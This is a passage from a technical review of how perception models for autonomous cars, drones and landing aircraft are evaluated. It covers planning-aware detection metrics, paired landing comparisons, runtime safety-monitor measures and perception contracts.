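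In another example, the cone is equally likely to be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the centre line, but the detector places it within 0.5 metres. Braking is better by 1.67 under the true distribution and by 5 under the detector's. The error only increases the advantage of the right action, so TIP is zero. The KL divergence from the true distribution of the cone's position to the detector's is infinite, because the detector assigns zero probability to positions where the cone can be.

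TIP can be large even when regret is zero. Its size is at least as large as the regret, provided the list of actions includes the one the planner chooses under q. In one test, false vehicles appeared on both sides of a car that was going straight. The car kept going straight, and PKL was only 0.25, but TIP was −61.7 because the planner now treated its path as dangerously close to other vehicles. Li and Yang regard this as a serious error that PKL misses. Judged only by what the car did, the error was harmless, although a similar error with less room around the car could have changed the decision.

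Li and Yang had ten human drivers compare 258 pairs of scenarios with real detection errors, to see which score the drivers agreed with when two scores conflicted. The drivers favoured TIP over PKL by 61% to 39%, and over NDS by 82% to 18%. As one detector trained for 15 rounds, its NDS tended to keep improving, but neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh round, so the later training may have brought little benefit to driving.

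### Weighting the errors that affect the plan

Engineers can keep the usual score but give more weight to the errors that matter for planning. In *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) do this for predictions of other vehicles' paths. They learn a cost function from recorded driving, choosing its weights so that low-cost paths resemble those the drivers took. They then calculate the gradient of this cost with respect to each predicted position, which measures how much a small change in the prediction would change the cost. Vehicles with larger gradients get more weight in the average error.

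In one example, two predictions for an oncoming vehicle both have an ADE of 0.075. One veers into the car's path and has a gradient of 0.90, while the other veers away and has a gradient of 0.21. After weighting, the first prediction's error is 25% higher than the second's. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) extends the approach to detectors.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, but a detector that misses a truck has made a large error. McAllister and colleagues therefore measure the change in the car's controls directly. For each pedestrian, they replace the actual path with several predicted ones, keep everyone else's path the same, and run the controller each time. They use the largest resulting change in the controls as that pedestrian's weight in the log loss used to train the prediction model. Because this only requires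 running the controller, it also works with controllers that have no usable gradient.

The trained models were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a road where pedestrians sometimes step out. Pedestrians crossed more often in the test than in training, which created a distribution shift. The table shows four of the training methods. Control error is the difference between the controls the planner chooses with predicted paths and those it chooses with true paths.

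| Training objective | Collisions in 100 runs | ADE (m) | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 11 | 2.09 | 0.59 |
| Matching the controls only | 14 | 3.48 | 0.63 |
| Log loss weighted by the controller's gradient | 4 | 1.98 | 0.60 |
| Log loss weighted by the largest change in controls | 1 | 2.14 | 0.55 |

The last method reduced collisions from 11 to 1 even though its ADE was slightly worse than with ordinary log loss. That drop is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 4 collisions and 1 could well be. Training on the controls alone did worst, so the generic loss was still useful once it had the right weights. Sampling predictions from the simulator's distribution of pedestrian behaviour, which amounts to a KL of zero, still led to two collisions. The planner received only five possible paths per pedestrian, so the dangerous one could be missing.

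### From recorded data to driving

PKL, TIP and the gradient-weighted errors are all open-loop scores. The model receives recorded data, so its output doesn't affect what it receives next. In closed-loop operation, the output moves the car and so changes the inputs that follow. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an open-loop test covers the situations an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test covers those the system gets itself into. A car that drifts towards the kerb may soon receive images unlike any in the recordings.

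Doubts about open-loop scores date back to at least 2018, when *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* found that the squared error between a model's actions and an expert's was only very weakly correlated with how well the model drove. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied eight models that predict other road users' paths. They put the models into a simulated car, with two different planners, and measured safety, speed and comfort.

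The study's figures imply that the correlation between prediction error (ADE) on recorded data and driving performance was about 0 with a simple planner called RVO and about +0.65 with a more sophisticated one called DESPOT. With DESPOT, then, cars tended to drive better when their predictors had larger errors. The correlation would be close to −1 if lower error always meant better driving. When the team measured ADE during the drives themselves, the correlations were about −0.77 for RVO and −0.5 for DESPOT. The team concluded that most of the mismatch arises because each predictor changes how the car behaves, and other road users respond to that. But measuring ADE this way requires closed-loop driving, and the driving could then be scored directly instead.

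The results for detectors were more encouraging. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran 16 detectors in CARLA with the same planner. They compared the open-loop scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's Driving Score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The correlations are absolute values.

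| Open-loop score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the plan's final position | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two scores based on the planner did worst. They measure the distance in metres between the plan made with true objects and the plan made with detected objects, so this is not a test of PKL itself, but it challenges the assumption that involving a planner makes a score more relevant. With 16 detectors, the gap between 0.852 and 0.784 could be due to chance, but the gaps for collisions are wider. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the Driving Score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars,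 which complete less of the route.

More recent work mostly scores complete driving systems, which turn sensor data into a path or controls. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker relation between open-loop error and driving performance in CARLA than earlier studies had. One reason is that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so average error is a poor measure of performance in emergencies. They therefore gave more weight to errors made when the model's uncertainty was high, which they detected by running it several times with random parts switched off. This raised the correlation by more than 13% over earlier open-loop scores, and by more in trials with a small remote-controlled car. Their score also combines several errors using optimised weights, which may account for part of the gain.

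*DriveE2E* (2025) compared five systems in simulations of real traffic. VAD had the smallest open-loop error, meaning its planned paths were closest to the recorded ones, but UniAD drove best. The system with the largest open-loop error also drove worst.

The strongest correlation comes from an open-loop score that judges what a plan would lead to. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving, takes a system's plan for the next four seconds and simulates the car following it while other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. Its PDM Score is

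PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time from collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a serious collision reduces the score to zero. A plan that differs from the human driver's but is equally safe can score just as well.

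Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for systems that had also driven in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. For eight systems, the rank correlation between PDMS and the closed-loop Driving Score was 0.90. For distance from the recorded path, where a perfect relation would be −1, they report −0.36 across seven systems, but the values they list give −0.14. The correlations for the two metrics are not fully comparable, because the two groups share only three systems and the benchmark counted slow driving differently for each group.

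The clearest exception to the 0.90 correlation is SafeDrive, which ranked third by PDMS but fifth in closed-loop driving. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.7 each time a car drives too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays can also build up. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little in NAVSIM, but on a long route the same slowness may make it miss a green light and eventually run out of time. Some of the differences in ranking may be noise, since repeated runs of one system can differ by about 5 points.

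The closed-loop score depends on which driving behaviors it penalizes. The driving system Hydra-NeXt, for example, scored 65.9 when slow driving counted against it and 73.9 when the benchmark reported efficiency separately.

A comparison of eight systems with different designs also doesn't show how well open-loop scores work when a team is improving a single design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Waymo, *Scaling laws of motion forecasting and planning*, in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of models but not across families. A generic loss may therefore work well for comparing two versions of one system but poorly for choosing between different systems.

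NAVSIM's second version adds a second stage to narrow the gap, in which the system plans again from artificial images that depend on its first plan. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the resulting scores correlate strongly with closed-loop scores in another simulator, nuPlan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version as open-loop evaluation and describes the second only as moving closer to closed-loop.

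### Changing the planner

Ivanovic and Pavone object that PKL depends on one particular planner. If the score gets worse, the detector could be at fault, or the planner could be handling the detector's errors badly. A planner may also favour models whose output suits its input format, and other developers may use a different planner. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's results illustrate the first problem. When they removed boxes that their formula rated as unimportant for driving, one detector's mean PKL fell from 79 to 44. They suggest that irrelevant objects had confused the planner. If so, much of the original score reflected the planner's weakness.

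Ivanovic and Pavone use a cost function because many planners can minimise the same one. This reduces dependence on a particular planner but doesn't remove it, since a cost function with different weights would give different gradients. McAllister and colleagues instead use the controller that will run in the car, arguing that this improves its performance.

Li and Yang accept that every score of this kind depends on the planner. They recommend that engineers test the planner thoroughly first and then compare scores only under that planner. To show why, they consider two versions of a car travelling at 14 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle that the detector misses. The first brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop, while the second brakes harder and needs about 20. For the first car, TIP is worst when the obstacle is 30 metres away, because the car could just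 have stopped at that distance but would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if the detector had seen it. The second car could have stopped for an obstacle at 25 metres, so the same missed detection leads to a collision that only the second car could have avoided.

In Tran and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of prediction models changed when the same planner had more computing time. With DESPOT running in real time, the car drove best with the simplest predictor, which assumes that everyone keeps a constant speed and takes a thousandth of a second to run. When the planner had 30 times as long in the simulator, that predictor fell to third. A neural network called HiVT rose from sixth to fourth, and another, S-LSTM, fell from third to sixth. The two rankings of the eight predictors have a correlation of 0.71. A faster onboard computer could therefore change which prediction model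 is best for the car.

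## How is landing performance turned into a measure of the model?

Engineers can judge a landing by measuring the touchdown, whereas no single moment shows how well a drive went. But the touchdown measurement reflects the whole aircraft, including its controller. To evaluate the model, engineers have to score the landing and then work out how much of the score is due to the model.

### Scoring a touchdown

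The table lists common ways to score a landing, with examples from the studies described below.

| What matters | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Landing in the right place | Share of touchdowns on the pad | 8 of 10 |
| Accuracy | Distance from the centreline | 0.51 m on average |
| Gentle contact | Vertical speed relative to the surface | 0.66 m/s on average |
| Harm to people below | Severity rating from 1 to 5 | 5 for causing a road accident |
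| Completing the mission | Landings that needed no second attempt | 6 of 10 |

In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) count a landing as safe only if both landing legs make contact and the position, vertical and horizontal speed, and pitch are all within set limits. The share of safe landings can't be calculated from the separate success rates for each condition. For example, if 95% of landings meet the position limit and 95% meet the speed limit, the share that meets both could be anywhere from 90% to 95%. *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters* (2026) similarly calls the angle at touchdown an incomplete measure because it leaves out speed and position.

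The limits also vary between studies, even within one research group. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur ran two studies of drones landing on a platform that rises and falls like a ship's deck. *Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction* (Prachand, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) accepts a contact speed of up to 1 m/s. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (Shankar, Prachand and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of 0.5 m/s, measured when the motors cut out, and cites an earlier study that allowed 1.5 m/s at contact. A landing with a contact speed of 1.2 m/s would therefore succeed under that earlier study's limit but fail under the 1 m/s limit.

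Harm to people is harder to quantify because researchers can't measure it in test landings. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) rated the possible outcomes if a 7 kg drone carrying medical equipment failed over a city. Their scale runs from 1 (no effect) to 5 (several deaths). Causing a road accident rates 5, hitting a person 4, hitting a building or power line 3, and hitting a parked vehicle 2. A parachute lowers the rating for hitting a person from 4 to 2, but a drone that parachutes onto a busy road can still cause a fatal crash. The emergency-landing system described earlier therefore rules out roads but permits spots with people. The ratings only put outcomes in order, so averaging them requires a further judgement about how much worse a 5 is than a 2.

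### Separating the model from the controller

To isolate the model's contribution, engineers can run each landing twice from the same starting conditions s. The controller receives the aircraft's true state (its position, speed and orientation) in one run and the model's estimate in the other. If U is the landing score, with higher values better, the cost of the model's errors is

average over s of [ U(s, true state) − U(s, model's estimate) ].

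Pairing the runs removes differences caused by easy and hard starts. The result resembles regret but has a stricter benchmark. Regret compares the model with someone who knows the true probabilities, while this controller is given the true state, which even an ideal model might not be able to recover from a foggy image. The result therefore includes loss from unavoidable uncertainty, much as log loss includes entropy.

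*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes this kind of swap in a flight simulator. The researchers replaced the landing controller's GPS and instrument data with position, height and orientation estimates from a vision system. They also replaced the vision system's height estimate with a barometer reading, a way to test one estimated quantity at a time.

*FalconWing* (Miao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared landings in pairs, using a 150-gram model aeroplane whose only sensor is a small camera. A neural network on the ground receives the latest image and the previous 30 commands, and adjusts the throttle and control surfaces 20 times a second. The team built a simulator from about 2,000 images of their indoor arena and, in it, trained the network to imitate a conventional controller that knew the aircraft's exact state.

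In each of ten real flights, a pilot brought the plane to about 20 metres from a landing pad 2 metres wide, then handed control to the network. The team coated the landing gear with powder to mark where the plane touched down. They then replayed the ten starting positions in the simulator, once with the network and once with the conventional controller.

| Setting | Input | Landed on the pad | Mean distance from the centreline |
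|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | True state | 10 of 10 | 0.15 m |
| Simulation | Camera | 10 of 10 | 0.37 m |
| Real flights | Camera | 8 of 10 | 0.51 m (8 landings) |

In simulation, using vision did not lower the success rate, but it increased the distance from the centreline by 22 cm. The distance was greater with vision in all ten pairs, by 3 to 65 cm, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In some landings, vision made little difference. In the first run, the plane landed 54 cm off the centreline with vision, but it was already 42 cm off with the true state.

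These runs do not measure perception alone, because the network replaces both the controller and the source of the state. Some of the 0.22 m may come from imperfect imitation. The team had considered feeding the conventional controller with position estimates from another vision model. That model's average error was 0.42 m, which they considered accurate, but its estimates jumped from one image to the next. A controller can cope better with a steady error than with a changing one, and average error doesn't distinguish the two.

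The real flights can't be compared with the plane's true state because the arena had no equipment to track it. Both failures followed a handover with the nose pointing steeply down, and the video also flickered. The simulated plane landed from the same two starting positions, so the simulator probably left out whatever caused the failures.

The paper gives the mean distance in the real flights as 41 cm, which is the total for the eight landings divided by ten. This treats each failure as a perfect landing. *Expert Switching for Robust AAV Landing* (2025) avoids this problem by counting a missed helipad as a large error. One of its detectors was accurate from 70 to 90 metres up but never found the helipad from 110 metres, and leaving out the trials from 110 metres would have hidden that failure.

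Ten flights are also weak evidence about a success rate. Eight successes in ten flights are consistent with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. Jiang and Yang point out that 10 landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 both give a rate of 100% but justify very different levels of confidence. A controller that fails a quarter of the time would land every flight in about 6% of ten-flight tests.

### When a second attempt hides the model's errors

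Prachand and colleagues compared two sources of position data on real hardware. Ten landings used a laboratory motion-capture system, which is very accurate, and ten used the drone's own camera. The drone uses a neural network to forecast the platform's height over the next six seconds and times its descent to arrive near a peak, when the platform is almost still. A safety check sends the drone back up if it no longer has enough room to slow down.

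| | Motion capture | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error (root mean square) | 8.7 cm | 8.8 cm |
| Vertical speed when the motors cut out | 0.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Vertical speed at contact | 0.63 m/s | 0.66 m/s |
| Landed on the first attempt | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The camera scores better on speed when the motors cut out, but slightly worse on speed at contact, after the drone has dropped the last few centimetres. The team also tuned the controller separately for each source, with a slower maximum descent for the camera, so they say the comparison does not isolate the effect of vision. Separate tuning shows what each complete system can do, but it may hide a weakness in the model that the controller compensates for.

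Shankar and colleagues ran 31 landings with motion capture and 20 with a camera, and the drone landed every time. Mean speeds when the motors cut out were nearly equal, at 0.29 and 0.27 m/s, but 77% of the motion-capture landings succeeded on the first attempt, compared with 50% of the camera landings. If this difference is real, the safety check kept estimation errors from causing hard landings by making the drone try again, which used more time and battery. The check used different acceleration measurements in the two groups, and that difference may account for some of the extra attempts.

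### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

A safety check or runtime monitor changes the outcome, so engineers need a way to separate its effect from the model's. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, do this with two running totals. After the model makes a prediction at time t, the system and its surroundings pass through a series of states z up to the end of the episode at time T. Each state has a safety reward r_S, which is low for a collision, and a mission reward r_M, which reflects progress on the job. The safety return and mission return are their sums:

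R_S = Σ r_S(z_k) and R_M = Σ r_M(z_k), for k from t+1 to T.

Let f be the model, m its monitor, and f* a perfect model that always gives the right answer. Averaging over the inputs that the system should handle gives three measures:

Safety Gain = average of [ R_S(f with m) − R_S(f) ]

Residual Hazard = average of [ R_S(f*) − R_S(f with m) ]

Availability Cost = average of [ R_M(f) − R_M(f with m) ]

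Adding Safety Gain and Residual Hazard cancels the terms for the monitored system and leaves the average of R_S(f*) − R_S(f). This is the safety lost because the model is imperfect, the same comparison as in the paired landings. The sum does not depend on the monitor, so a better monitor raises Safety Gain and lowers Residual Hazard by the same amount.

The definitions assume that right answers always lead to the best outcome. This might not be true if irrelevant objects can confuse the planner, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi suspected of theirs.

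Engineers usually can't calculate the exact returns, because they would have to know how the system and its surroundings would behave after each prediction, in every kind of weather and light. They would also need the right answer for every possible input, and a method that supplied those answers would make the model unnecessary. Guerin and colleagues therefore replace the full range of inputs with a labelled test set and the true returns with a rule that approximates them. The accuracy of the results depends on how closely the test set matches real operation and how closely the rule matches real consequences.

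Under one common rule, the safety return is 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong prediction and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 when the monitor rejects a correct prediction and 1 otherwise. Dario and colleagues' runway-monitoring results follow this pattern. The rule treats all errors the same, wherever they occur.

A simulator makes the calculation more realistic because researchers can repeat a run with and without the monitor. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. They ran the scenario 53 times with faults such as smoke or sun flare in the images. When they scored each image separately, the monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of 0.065.

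The monitor had a Safety Gain and a Residual Hazard of 0.075 each, and an Availability Cost of 0.80, when scored by collisions and driving time. It prevented only half of the accidents and eliminated 80% of the driving. One alarm stops the car for the rest of the run, so a small share of false alarms can prevent most of the journey.

### Which landing zone does the drone choose?

The same paper applies its measures to the drone that must make an emergency landing in a city. The main model works from a reduced image to save time, but the monitor examines a small patch around each candidate spot at full resolution. The monitor rejects the spot if the patch appears to contain a forbidden surface. The test used 70 labelled images, each in its original form and with five kinds of alteration, for 420 in total. Guerin and colleagues left out Availability Cost because the only purpose of an emergency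 landing is safety.

They evaluated the monitor in two ways. One counts how many of the unsafe candidates it rejects. The other scores the zone that the drone finally chooses, with and without the monitor. A zone's safety score is 0 if it contains any forbidden pixel, and otherwise

κ + (1 − κ)(1 − h),

where h is the average hazard of the permitted surfaces, from 0 to 1, and κ sets a gap between the worst permitted zone and a forbidden one. With κ = 0.5, low vegetation scores 1 and tree canopy 0.5.

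| Evaluation | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 |

The monitor removes about 80% of the hazard if we count candidates, but about a third (0.108 out of 0.320) if we consider the zone chosen.

Guerin and colleagues attribute the difference to safe candidates that the monitor wrongly rejects, which the count leaves out. Suppose the model's top choice is a patch of grass, with a safety score of 1. If the monitor rejects it and the drone moves on to a tree, the score falls to 0.5 and the Safety Gain for that image is −0.5. If the monitor rejects every candidate and the drone parachutes onto a road, the Safety Gain is −1. The count of rejected candidates can't be negative, because it rises when the monitor rejects an unsafe spot but doesn't fall when the monitor rejects a safe one. It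 also rises when the monitor rejects an unsafe spot that the drone would never have chosen.

### Better than a parachute?

The separate emergency-landing paper by Guerin and colleagues compares the system with cutting the motors and opening a parachute on the spot. It scores the true hazard of each landing place on the same scale as before, from 0 for low vegetation to 1 for any forbidden surface. The table shows how much the average hazard falls when the model chooses where to land, and how much further it falls with the full-resolution monitor.

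| Images | Reduction from the model's choice | Further reduction from the monitor | Unsafe candidates rejected | Safe candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.502 | 0.144 | 81.6% | 10.5% |
| Altered brightness | 0.396 | 0.144 | 86.3% | 16.5% |
| Fog | 0.327 | 0.099 | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Motion blur | 0.321 | 0.026 | 94.1% | 50.5% |
| Shifted pixels | 0.500 | 0.134 | 69.5% | 14.1% |
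| Pixel trap (a sensor fault) | 0.519 | 0.087 | 85.8% | 17.0% |

The system beat the parachute on average in every condition, though by less in fog. About four-fifths of the improvement came from the model's choice and the rest from the monitor.

Under motion blur, the monitor rejected the largest share of unsafe spots but improved the landing least, because it also rejected half of the safe ones. A more cautious version had the same problem on images with shifted pixels. It rejected 82.1% of unsafe spots, up from 69.5%, but the monitor's contribution to safety fell from 0.134 to 0.053. Choosing between the two versions by detection rate would have led to worse landings.

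No drone flew in this test. The camera points forward at an angle and doesn't capture the ground directly below, so the team used the area at the bottom centre of the image as a stand-in for where the parachute would land. The scoring assumes that the drone reaches the spot it chose, and it gives a parked car the same hazard as a busy road, even though the team's earlier safety analysis rated the car 2 and the road 5.

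### Scores that stop before touchdown

Work on landing larger aircraft often scores the model at an earlier stage. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage vision system that draws a box around the runway, finds features such as the runway's corners inside the box, and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The paper's benchmark of about 110,000 artificial images of major airports tests only the first stage.

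Its main score is mean average precision (mAP), which averages a detector's average precision over increasingly strict requirements for box overlap. Many airports have several runways, so the team also had to decide which ones count. A runway is inside the design domain if the aircraft is in a suitable position to approach it, and in the margin if the aircraft is just outside that range of positions. An extended score, e-mAP, treats runways in the margin as optional and counts whichever of them give the detector its best result.

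| Runways in the training labels | mAP, inside the domain | mAP, margin included | e-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain only | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.688 |
| Margin included | 0.627 | 0.694 | 0.698 |

Which detector is better depends on which runways count. In an actual landing, that would depend on what the later stages do with a runway the aircraft isn't lined up to use, and the benchmark does not include those stages.

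Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) work on the second stage in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network predicts the image coordinates of the runway's four corners and a standard deviation for each coordinate. They trained it with log loss on an earlier version of the LARD images. The best of three network designs had an average error of half a pixel.

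They also scored the network's predicted uncertainty. Calibration measures whether this uncertainty matches the actual errors. For example, about 95% of the true coordinates should lie within two standard deviations of the prediction. The network was slightly overconfident, and the team estimates that widening its standard deviations by about 20% would correct this. Sharpness measures how narrow the predictions are, and the typical standard deviation was about one pixel. Both scores are necessary because even a perfectly calibrated network would be useless for landing if its uncertainty were 50 pixels.

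The system also uses the predicted uncertainty in an integrity check, which the team adapted from a method for detecting faulty GPS satellite signals. It finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, then calculates where the real runway's corners would appear from there. It divides each difference between the predicted and calculated coordinates by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the total should exceed 6 only about 5% of the time. If the total exceeds the chosen threshold, the corners do not fit any plausible view of the runway, and the system rejects them all.

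To test the check, the team moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's predictions, imitating a mistake the network had made on a real case. The totals for these faulty predictions were clearly separate from those for normal predictions. But the check can miss a fault that affects every corner in a similar way. If all four predicted corners shift left together, a slightly different aircraft position may fit them almost perfectly.

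The team tested the network and the check on individual images. No controller acted on the predictions, so the study has no landings to evaluate. It also doesn't measure how often the check would interrupt a good approach. The network can process at least 30 images a second, so even if the check wrongly rejected only 1% of them, a one-minute approach would include about 18 false alarms. Their effect would depend on whether the aircraft ignores an isolated rejection or abandons the landing.

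## Can a safe-landing requirement be turned into a limit on model error?

Valentin and colleagues found that their runway network was off by half a pixel on average, but that figure alone isn't enough to determine whether an aircraft using the network would land safely. Engineers can instead start with a requirement for the landing, calculate how much error the aircraft can tolerate at each point of the approach, and test the model against those limits. The test itself needs only the model and labelled images.

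### Perception contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use a limit of this kind called a perception contract. Let x be the true state of the aircraft (its position, heading, pitch and speed), e the environment, such as the lighting, and h(x, e) the model's estimate of the state. A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

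- Conformance: h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state and environment under consideration.
- Correctness: the aircraft meets the landing requirement whenever every estimate lies in M(x), whichever permitted estimates the controller receives.

If both conditions hold, the aircraft lands safely with the real model, because conformance ensures that the model's estimate is inside M(x) at each step, so the correctness analysis covers the aircraft's next state.

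Larger sets make conformance easier and correctness harder. Separating the two lets engineers analyse correctness mathematically, because it depends on the controller and the physics of flight. Conformance depends on the vision system, which is far too complex for current verification tools, but engineers can test conformance on images without flying.

A simple descent shows why the permitted error depends on the state. Suppose the aircraft must stay within a corridor that narrows towards the runway, and estimates its position once at each of three checkpoints. One controller removes all of the estimated sideways offset before the next checkpoint, and another removes half. The numbers are illustrative.

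| Distance to touchdown | Corridor, either side of the centreline | Permitted error, full correction | Permitted error, half correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 40 m | 25 m | 10 m |
| 1,000 m | 25 m | 15 m | 5 m |
| 500 m | 15 m | 9 m | 3 m |
| Touchdown | 9 m | | |

If the controller corrects the full estimated offset, the aircraft's offset at the next checkpoint equals the error in the estimate, so the permitted error is the corridor's width there. If it corrects only half, half of the old offset also remains, which leaves less room for error. Changing the controller therefore changes the limit, even if the runway, corridor and vision model stay the same.

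Average error can be misleading here. With the full-correction controller, a model that is always off by 10 m breaks the limit at 500 m. A model with errors of 24, 14 and 8 m at the three checkpoints averages about 15 m but stays within the limit at all of them.

The direction of an error can matter too. Suppose the half-correction aircraft is 40 m to the right of the centreline at 2,000 m. The aircraft misses the next part of the corridor if the model underestimates that offset by more than 10 m, but the model could overestimate it by up to 90 m without causing a miss. A contract can allow for this because M(x) doesn't have to be symmetrical around the true state.

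### Fitting a contract to data

Li and colleagues build a contract from samples, using a ball of estimates with centre c(x) and radius r(x) as the permitted set. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw n random combinations of state and environment, and run the vision system on an image of each.
2. Fit c(x) by regression, which predicts the model's typical estimate from the true state. The centre absorbs any steady bias.
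3. Fit r(x) by quantile regression, which finds a function of x that a chosen share of the remaining errors fall below.
4. Calculate a region that contains every state the aircraft could reach if all its estimates stayed inside the balls.
5. Compare this region with the requirement. If it always stays inside, the contract is correct. If at some moment it lies completely outside, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states into smaller groups, drop environments in which the model's errors are large, and fit the contract again.

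The samples give a measured conformance p̂, the share of estimates that fall inside the contract. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, relates this to the true share p. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

To keep the gap below ε, engineers need n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples. Li and colleagues wanted a true conformance of 90%, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, so they needed n = 6.91/0.0002, or about 34,500 samples, and a measured conformance of at least 91%. They used 40,000 samples. Halving ε would raise the required number to about 138,000, while cutting δ to a tenth would raise it to only about 46,000.

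Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before sampling. The procedure fits the radius to the same samples it uses to measure conformance, so the measured share of conforming samples may be slightly too high. Measuring conformance on a fresh set of test images would avoid this.

### Low sun on the approach

The team applied the procedure to a simulated aircraft that used the actual code of a prototype vision system. The approach began 2,300 metres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres and followed a 3° slope at 10 metres per second. The aircraft was required to stay within a series of shrinking boxes around this path, and would have to abandon the approach if it left them. The environment had two variables, the brightness of ambient light and the angle of a spotlight that stood in for the sun.

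After 12 rounds of refinement, the procedure found a set of lighting conditions for which the contract was correct, with a measured conformance of 92.4%. It removed many conditions with an ambient brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15, on a scale where the reference condition is 1.0. It also removed a patch where brightness was near 1.0 but the sun was at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14° to 23°), because glare made the runway too bright for the system to find its key points. With the sun at the same angles and an ambient brightness of 0.4 to 0.6, the sun made up for the missing light and the system worked reliably, so a rule based on brightness alone would get both cases wrong.

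Simulated landings broadly supported the result. All 30 approaches in the accepted conditions met the requirement, and 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions did not. The two safe approaches in rejected conditions are consistent with the result because the procedure rejects any conditions it can't show to be safe.

The accepted starting states covered a narrow range, with heights from 118 to 122 metres and speeds within 0.01 metres per second of the target. When the team widened the heights to a range from 100 to 140 metres and tripled the range of starting distances, the procedure returned a counterexample, a set of states and lighting conditions from which all 30 simulated approaches failed.

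The mathematical argument also requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, but the target was for only 90% to do so. The 30 safe approaches produced about 30,000 estimates, and 98.6% were inside, which leaves about 14 outside per approach. One of the 30 approaches left the region the analysis calculated, although it still met the requirement. The evidence that occasional violations are harmless therefore comes from the simulated landings, and 30 landings are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

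Conformance also depends on how engineers choose the samples, which is why it was 92.4% in one set and 98.6% in the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if conditions in service follow the sampled distribution. Snow on the runway could cause estimates to violate the contract, and the 40,000 samples would not show how often.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this problem by combining the safety analysis with a check in the environment where the system will operate. Its model of the vision system uses ranges of probabilities, and its guarantee is probabilistic. Another difficulty is that if the calculation of reachable states is too cautious, engineers may be unable to certify a safe system. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*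 (2025) presents a different way to calculate these states for systems with bounded estimation error, demonstrates it on aircraft taxiing, and uses it to design controllers that tolerate the error. Both methods still need a realistic description of how wrong the model can be.

### Bounding the true position in flight

The true state x of an aircraft in service is unknown, so M(x) can't be used to check the estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) instead uses an inverse perception contract, which takes the estimate and returns a set that should contain the true value.

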